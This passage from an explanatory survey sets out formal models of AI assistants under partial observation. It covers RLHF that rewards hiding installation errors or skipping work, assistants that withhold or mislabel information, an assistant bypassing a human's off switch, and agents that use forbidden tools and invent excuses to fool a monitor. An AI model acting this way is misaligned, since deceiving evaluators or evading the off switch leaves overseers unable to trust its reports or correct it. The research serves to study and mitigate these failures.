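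Sometimes the best response is also too hard to compute, and the modeller has to train or program an attacker. If this attacker gains a lot, the policy is weak, but a small gain may only mean that the attacker is weak. ReBeL beat one program designed to find flaws in poker policies by 0.881 big blinds per hand. That program could only call in the first two rounds of betting and had four options after that. The result is good evidence that ReBeL holds up against that attacker, but it does not show how much a better one could win.

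Next, the modeller should change the prior without changing the policy. The guard's best plan for a belief of 0.4 that the spy wants office A loses at most 1 to a spy who wants A and 0.5 to one who wants B, so its loss at 0.4 is 0.7. If the true probability is 0.6, the loss rises to 0.8. The plan that is best at even odds loses 0.75 whatever the probability, so a guard who doubts the 0.4 might accept the extra loss of 0.05. The modeller should also rerun the solver at the new priors, because a small change can alter the policy. When half of all sellers are honest, for instance, a buyer without a mechanic should act on the word "good" if more than a third of cars are good, but not if fewer are.

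The last test uses an opponent who does something the model doesn't allow. When the mechanic's test is free and half the sellers are honest, the buyer's best policy is to buy only if the seller says "good" and the mechanic agrees, which gains 0.26 per car. If the opportunists can also forge favourable reports, a buyer following this policy buys all their bad cars and gains only 0.06. If all sellers were such opportunists, the buyer would lose 0.2 per car. Computing the best response in the original model wouldn't reveal this, because forgery isn't among the seller's actions there.

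If the policy fails, the modeller can add the new action and solve the game again. A program can sometimes do this during play. ReBeL considers at most nine actions at each point in a hand of poker, but if its opponent bets some other amount, it adds that bet to its tree and searches again. It can do so because the rules of poker define the possible bets, while there is no complete list of the ways to sell a bad car.

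## Modelling an AI assistant whose evaluator sees only part of its work

An AI assistant that works on someone's computer knows things that its user doesn't. The user may see only a log or a final answer, but still has to judge the work, act on it or decide whether to stop it. Four recent models describe this situation. They differ in their assumptions about whether the assistant shares the user's goals and what the user knows about its policy, and in their conclusions about when the assistant will hide something and whether hiding it does harm.

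### Training on what looks good

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An evaluator compares pairs of attempts at a task, and a program infers from these choices how much reward each attempt deserves. The model then learns to produce attempts with a high inferred reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the evaluator sees only part of each attempt. They assume that

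- the assistant sees the full state, while the evaluator sees observations that depend only on the state;
- the evaluator forms a belief about what happened from these observations, and this belief doesn't change when the assistant's policy does;
- the evaluator prefers run x to run y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much better x seems and β sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better-looking run;
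- the training program wrongly assumes that the evaluator sees everything.

Let G be the true total reward of a run and G_obs the evaluator's estimate of it. The run's *overestimation error* is G_obs − G if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its *underestimation error* is G − G_obs if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all the runs that a policy π produces gives its true value J(π), its apparent value J_obs(π) and its average errors E⁺(π) and E⁻(π), so that

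J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this policy can be worse than a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the reference.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower underestimation error but a lower true value than the reference.

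Overjustification means giving up too much to make a good impression. In one example, a PhD student spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work to an adviser, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

### A hidden installation error

In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. A successful CUDA installation is worth 10 and a failed one −5. The assistant can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so successes still appear in the log but failures don't. A hidden failure is worth −5 − r, where r reflects the evaluator's dislike of having failures hidden.

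A log that mentions only the drivers therefore has two explanations. Either the assistant stopped after installing them, which gives a total of 1, or it failed to install CUDA and hid the error, which gives a total of −4 − r. Let h be the probability the evaluator assigns to the second explanation.

Suppose r is 1, h is 0.5 and CUDA installs successfully half the time. The evaluator values the silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, and a log with an error message at 1 − 5 = −4. If β is 1, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88% of the time. An evaluator who saw both runs in full would prefer the hidden failure only 27% of the time.

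The table compares this case with a harder one, in which the installation works 10% of the time and the evaluator is more suspicious.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True value (50% success, h = 0.5) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, h = 0.9) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

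In the first case, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. Selecting this policy is deceptive inflation, because its overestimation error is 1.5, while the best policy, which logs errors, has none. Hiding errors looks better than logging them whenever h is below 5/(5 + r). With r at 1, RLHF would select the honest policy only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

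A more suspicious evaluator doesn't always lead RLHF to a better policy. In the second case the best policy is to stop, but a suspicious evaluator assumes the silent log hides a failure. RLHF therefore selects the policy that attempts a hopeless installation and logs the errors, which is overjustification. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no value of h leads RLHF to the best policy. Hiding errors always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because it produces the same silent log after a failure and occasionally a visible success.

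An assistant can also get credit for work it never did. In a second example, it can install NumPy, a Python library, with a default setting that logs only errors. If the evaluator is 90% sure that an empty log means success, the assistant has an incentive to skip the installation. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the assistant instead produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

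Lang and colleagues trained policies on the choices of a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example, the policies stopped hiding errors and started logging them at exactly the point the formula predicts.

### Why one failure or the other must occur

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't among those that look best to the evaluator, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

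This follows from the equation for J_obs. The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. That requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ with a higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ with a lower true value is overjustification. Neither definition involves intention, so a policy can meet one even if nothing in the assistant represents the evaluator's beliefs.

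The theorem requires deterministic observations, meaning that the same run always looks the same to the evaluator. Different runs can still look alike, as they do with the silent log. A mechanic who is right 80% of the time doesn't give deterministic observations, because the same car can get either verdict. The algebra also holds for random observations, but RLHF may then not select the policy with the highest J_obs. The rate at which the evaluator chooses one run over another would be an average over the possible observations, and RLHF would generally infer the wrong rewards from it.

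Because observations depend only on the state, the model also leaves out assistants that describe their own work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that manages someone's money and falsely reports that the money is growing.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

The problem disappears if the evaluator knows the assistant's policy and reasons correctly. If the evaluator knows that the assistant always tries to install CUDA and hides errors, a silent log can only mean a hidden failure, so h is 1. In the first case above, the policy's apparent value then becomes (11 − 5)/2 = 3, its true value.

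The same holds for any policy. Such an evaluator's beliefs are calibrated, so its errors cancel out on average and J_obs equals J. Lang and colleagues point out that this evaluator could give correct feedback without seeing any logs, by working out how well the policy does on average.

They call this case unrealistic. The right value of h is 0 for an assistant that always stops and 1 for one that always hides its failures, so the evaluator would have to revise h every time training changed the policy.

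### What feedback can still identify

A more practical remedy is to leave the evaluator's belief imperfect but give the training program a description of it. The program can then treat each choice as reflecting the evaluator's average over several possible runs. Lang and colleagues show that unlimited feedback then determines the true return of every run up to a constant and what they call the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity is the set of all changes to the rewards that leave the evaluator's estimate the same after every possible observation.

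In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was discarding error messages. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, feedback shows only that their average reward is 10. Both rewards could be 10, or the reward could be 30 for success while discarding messages and −10 for success without discarding them. A program that chose the second pair of rewards would train the assistant to hide errors, even though its model of the evaluator was correct.

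The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. The only two runs that look alike are a quiet success and stopping after Python. The program can determine the value of stopping from other runs and use it to work out the value of a quiet success.

In four test cases where ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy, a program that knew the evaluator's belief chose the best one in three. One of those three choices was lucky, because the feedback didn't determine which policy was best. The program also needs to know what the evaluator believes about entire runs, which nobody knows for a real person. When the feedback is unambiguous, small mistakes in the assumed belief cause only small mistakes in the inferred rewards.

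### An assistant with the same goals

In Emmons and colleagues' model, the human and the AI assistant share a reward function that only the human fully knows, which makes the model an *assistance game*. With partial observability, it is also a Dec-POMDP, so Emmons and colleagues look mainly for the pair of policies that is best for both the human and the assistant.

Shared goals can remove the incentive to hide errors. Suppose an assistant is about to install CUDA on a machine where logging is switched off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the human does best not to run it and gets 0. If the assistant switches logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a success and the two average 0.5, so the best assistant reveals its errors.

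Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why even a helpful assistant might interfere with the human's observations by choosing the less informative of two otherwise equivalent actions.

An assistant may interfere with what a human observes in order to pass on what it knows. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. Some won't work with the other software on the machine, and only the assistant knows which. If the assistant can't send messages, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that whatever the human picks will work. In this game, every optimal pair of policies involves interference.

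An assistant may mislead the human to find out what the human wants. Suppose the human is choosing between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. The human strongly prefers either ordinary or graphics processors, but the assistant doesn't know which. If the human picks the better machine, the choice reveals only a minor preference between brands. The assistant can instead make one machine look as if it had graphics processors, see which one the human picks, and use that to schedule later jobs.

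An assistant may withhold information to prevent mistakes. In one example, a human chooses between two settings, one of which is better by either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact difference, while a summary identifies only the better setting. The human makes more mistakes when the difference seems small, and the chance of a mistake follows the formula for Lang and colleagues' evaluator, with β equal to 1. With the summary, the human expects a difference of 4, chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and gains an average of 3.93 over the worse setting. With the manual, the human chooses correctly 73.1% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% when it is 7, for an average gain of 3.86. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual.

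The first reason disappears if the assistant has no private information or can send the human unlimited free messages. The second disappears if the assistant and the human can both send such messages, or if the human uses the choice as a code, for instance by picking the first machine to mean "I prefer graphics processors". Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible. The third depends on how people make mistakes, and a human who always chose the better setting would do equally well with the manual or the summary.

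### Judging the whole policy

Removing versions from the list looks like interference only if each removal is judged separately. A human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the shorter list which versions work. The full list would have shown every available version but not which ones were compatible, so each list gives information that the other lacks.

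Emmons and colleagues prove that, under their definition of interference for whole policies, every assistance game has at least one best pair of human and assistant policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere. If the assistant's policy withholds information, the assistant can switch to one that reveals more, and the pair does no worse because the human can ignore the extra information. Most of the proof rules out an endless series of ever more informative policies.

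The theorem doesn't cover a human who makes mistakes, and the pair of policies it guarantees may require an implausible code. In the two-computer example, the assistant interferes, by either definition, in every best pair in which the human picks the better-looking machine.

### How much should the assistant hide?

In Emmons and colleagues' experiment, a simulated human chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, only one of which the human can see. The assistant sees some of the hidden numbers and can remove products from view. The human then chooses from the remaining products, favouring the highest visible number with varying reliability.

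Suppose the assistant sees two of the hidden numbers. A human who chooses at random averages 1. If the assistant removes all but the most promising product, it effectively makes the choice, and the average rises to 1.21. But a human who always picks the highest visible number averages 1.33 when the assistant removes nothing, so removing all but one product would lower that human's average to 1.21. For most humans, the best number of removals is between these two extremes, and it grows as the assistant sees more of the hidden numbers. When the assistant sees none, every removal lowers the average, as the theory predicts.

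The simulation covers only one simple game and assumes that the human infers nothing from what is missing. A person might well notice that three of the five products were gone.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because the human's beliefs stay calibrated. But that requires the human to know the assistant's policy, and shared goals don't guarantee this. A human who doesn't know that the assistant sometimes mislabels computers would form a false belief about a mislabelled machine. Under several of the definitions discussed earlier, that would be deception even if its purpose were helpful.

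### An off switch

The evaluator may also be able to stop the assistant. In the original off-switch game (2017), an assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or prevent the action. The human knows their own preferences and everything the assistant knows, so an assistant that wants what the human wants can always safely wait.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each party private information. They keep the shared payoff and assume that the game has a single round, the human is rational, and asking the human carries no penalty. In most of their results the two policies are again the best possible pair, so the human knows how the assistant decides when to wait.

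In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

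If the assistant always waits, the human must decide based on the version alone. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the human allows it only on version 2.0. The overall average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The best pair of policies does better, with an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant runs legacy code without asking, because that code is worth 1 on average and never does much harm. It asks first when it has modern code, and the human allows it to run only on version 2.0. So an assistant that shares the human's goals sometimes bypasses a rational human's off switch, because asking would lead the human to stop legacy code on version 1.0, where it works well.

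If either party could tell the other everything it knew, they would run only the two good combinations and average 2. The better-informed party could then make every decision. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant loses nothing by always waiting if its information adds nothing to the human's, and that it never needs to wait if the human's information adds nothing to its own.

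Between these extremes, telling the human more can make the assistant wait less. One variant of the game has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| Value of running the code | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only whether the version starts with 1 or 2, the assistant does best to wait every time. The human then allows the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the human sees the full version number, always waiting averages 7/6, but the best pair of strategies averages 8/6. In that pair, the assistant runs type A without asking, and the human prevents only type B on version 1.0.

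Limited communication can have the same effect. Letting the assistant send more messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, but Garber and colleagues show that in some games, adding a single possible message makes an assistant that always waited almost never wait. The new information lets the pair run the code in exactly the right cases, which they couldn't do before, but doing so may require the assistant to act alone.

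Bypassing the switch helps here only because the assistant and the human share the same payoff. A designer who doubts that they do could require the assistant to wait every time. In the first game, this rule lowers the payoff by 0.75 per decision if the assistant shares the human's goals, but it keeps the switch working if the assistant doesn't.

### A monitor that sees everything

The fourth model brings back an assistant that wants a good evaluation, and adds a monitor that sees the whole run. In Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, the game has three steps:

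1. An agent does a task and earns a reward based on the part of its work that an evaluator sees.
2. A monitor reads the full record of the run and either accuses the agent of a particular deception or reports that it found none.
3. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's report. It awards the monitor c points for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for a false accusation or a missed deception. The agent loses λ times the monitor's score.

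Li and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which the monitor makes the best possible report on every run, including runs that the agent would never produce, and the agent chooses its policy expecting this. If the verifier is always right, the agent is honest in every such equilibrium, provided that

- at least one of the truly best policies is honest;
- for every dishonest policy, the expected penalty exceeds what the policy gains from the evaluator's errors.

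In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, hiding errors gains 1.5 from the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose c is 1 and the monitor exposes every hidden failure, so the policy incurs the penalty half the time. The second condition then requires λ to be above 3. However, any λ above 2 is enough to make this policy unprofitable, because hiding errors looks better than logging them by only 1.

The verifier can also make mistakes, as long as they never change a score by as much as c/2. On an honest run, a correct report scores c more than a false accusation. If errors lower the correct report's score by c/2 and raise the false accusation's by c/2, the two scores are equal and the monitor has no reason to prefer the truth. Verifier errors also make the conditions on the penalty stricter.

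### Training against the monitor

Li and colleagues trained three small language models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on three tasks. In a role-playing task, the model plays a professional with a hidden motive or a mistake that only the model knows about, and a user asks about it. In SearchQA, the model answers questions by searching, but can also access the correct answers, which it is forbidden to use. In WebShop, it buys products and has two restricted tools that make the job easier.

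The monitor was also a language model. For each accusation, it had to name the behaviour, quote evidence and explain how the evidence supported the accusation. A text search checked that the quotations were genuine, and then the verifier, another language model, judged whether they supported the accusation. Both the agent and the monitor kept learning.

The alternatives were plain reinforcement learning for task reward, the same training mixed with general safety training, a fixed monitor that gives only a verdict, an agent trained to check its own reasoning, and the new method with a monitor that doesn't learn. Each table cell gives percentages for the three models in the order above. "Honest success" means completing the task without the forbidden tool.

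| Training | Role-playing: deception | SearchQA: forbidden use | SearchQA: honest success | WebShop: honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 / 80.9 / 69.0 | 0.2 / 0.9 / 0.1 | 15.8 / 27.6 / 33.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 93.4 / 76.7 / 30.9 | 99.7 / 99.9 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.6 / 0 |
| With safety training | 92.5 / 75.6 / 18.1 | 99.9 / 100 / 99.8 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.6 / 0 |
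| Fixed verdict monitor | 86.7 / 80.0 / 80.1 | 100 / 99.7 / 37.0 | 0 / 0.1 / 35.1 | 17.2 / 15.6 / 76.6 |
| Self-monitoring | 87.9 / 86.2 / 73.7 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 21.9 / 27.0 | 0 / 1.6 / 0 |
| New method, fixed monitor | 60.4 / 22.4 / 96.6 | 48.0 / 97.3 / 24.8 | 21.3 / 0 / 37.6 | 0 / 14.1 / 80.5 |
| New method, learning monitor | 6.3 / 9.4 / 7.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 38.2 / 46.8 / 47.4 | 67.2 / 79.7 / 85.9 |

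The SearchQA results fit Lang and colleagues' theory well. The untrained models hardly ever used the forbidden answers, but after plain reinforcement learning they used them almost every time. Li and colleagues write that plain training drove deception to nearly 100% on all the tasks, but in role-playing it lowered Qwen3-8B's deception rate from 69.0% to 30.9%.

With the fixed verdict monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply, because the agents found excuses that the monitor accepted. Some invented respectable reasons for what they had done, while others confessed to a mistake when they had acted deliberately. A monitor that keeps learning can catch up with new excuses. The advantage of continued learning was much smaller for the largest model in WebShop, where the fixed version of the new method reached 80.5% honest success and the learning version 85.9%, each with a margin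 of 7 to 8 points.

### What the near-zero rates establish

The zeros in SearchQA are solid evidence about one behaviour, because the experimenters can count uses of a known tool. The agents didn't reach zero by giving up, since honest success rose above its level before training. The self-monitoring version of Gemma, by contrast, stopped using the forbidden answers but also stopped succeeding.

Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled which answers were deceptive. Its labels matched those of human judges on 93.3% of 480 samples, so its error rate is about as large as the role-playing rates of 6% to 9% that it measured. The fall from as much as 88% is far too large for such errors to explain, but the true role-playing rates could be noticeably higher or lower than reported.

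The experiments also don't show that the theorem's conditions held. Li and colleagues estimate an error of 0.18c for the main verifier, well below the limit of c/2. But they calculate this from how often it wrongly rejected or accepted reports, while the theorem requires the error to stay within the limit for every possible run and report. A verifier with a low average error could still accept one particular excuse every time, and an agent that found this excuse would keep using it.

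Without the search for genuine quotations, the verifier accepted about half of the invalid reports, and without step-by-step reasoning it rejected 87% of the valid ones. In both cases the agents went back to using the forbidden answers almost every time.

In one test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, monitored the Qwen3-8B agent, and deception stayed just as low. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that weak systems could oversee stronger ones. But the verifier in this test was still Qwen3-8B, so one of the two overseers was as capable as the agent. All the tests also used the same three environments as training, and the monitor can expose only deception that leaves evidence in the record.

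### Which assumption drives which result

The models differ most in what the human is supposed to know about the assistant's policy.

| Model | What the assistant maximises | What the human knows about its policy | What removes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with partial observations | How good its work looks | Nothing, and the human's belief doesn't adapt | A human who knows the policy and reasons correctly |
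| Assistance game | The human's own reward | Everything, in the best pairs | Free, unlimited messages and a human who makes no mistakes |
| Off-switch game | The human's own reward | Everything, in most results | An assistant that can tell the human all it knows |
| Agent, monitor and verifier | Apparent reward minus penalties | Nothing is needed, because the monitor sees the run | An accurate verifier and a large enough penalty |

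Deceptive inflation and overjustification depend on the human not knowing the assistant's policy. Theorists looking for an equilibrium usually assume that the human does know it, and under that assumption they will find neither on average, even if the incentives are bad in practice.

Interference and bypassing the off switch instead come from private information that the assistant can't easily share. In the assistance game, the assistant has to edit the list of CUDA versions even when the human knows exactly how it does so. In the off-switch game, Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the assistant's decision to wait reveals. The first file-deletion game then has the same outcome as before, but giving such a human more information can now lower the payoff, so a helpful assistant may have a reason to withhold it.

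Free messages solve the problem in the two models with shared goals because the assistant has no reason to lie. They wouldn't solve it in Lang and colleagues' model, where the assistant would learn to send whatever messages raised its evaluation.

The fourth model requires someone who can see the whole run, but it doesn't require shared goals or a human who knows the policy. If the monitor and the verifier saw only the installation log, they couldn't tell an assistant that hid a failure from one that stopped after installing the drivers, so they would have to penalise both or neither.
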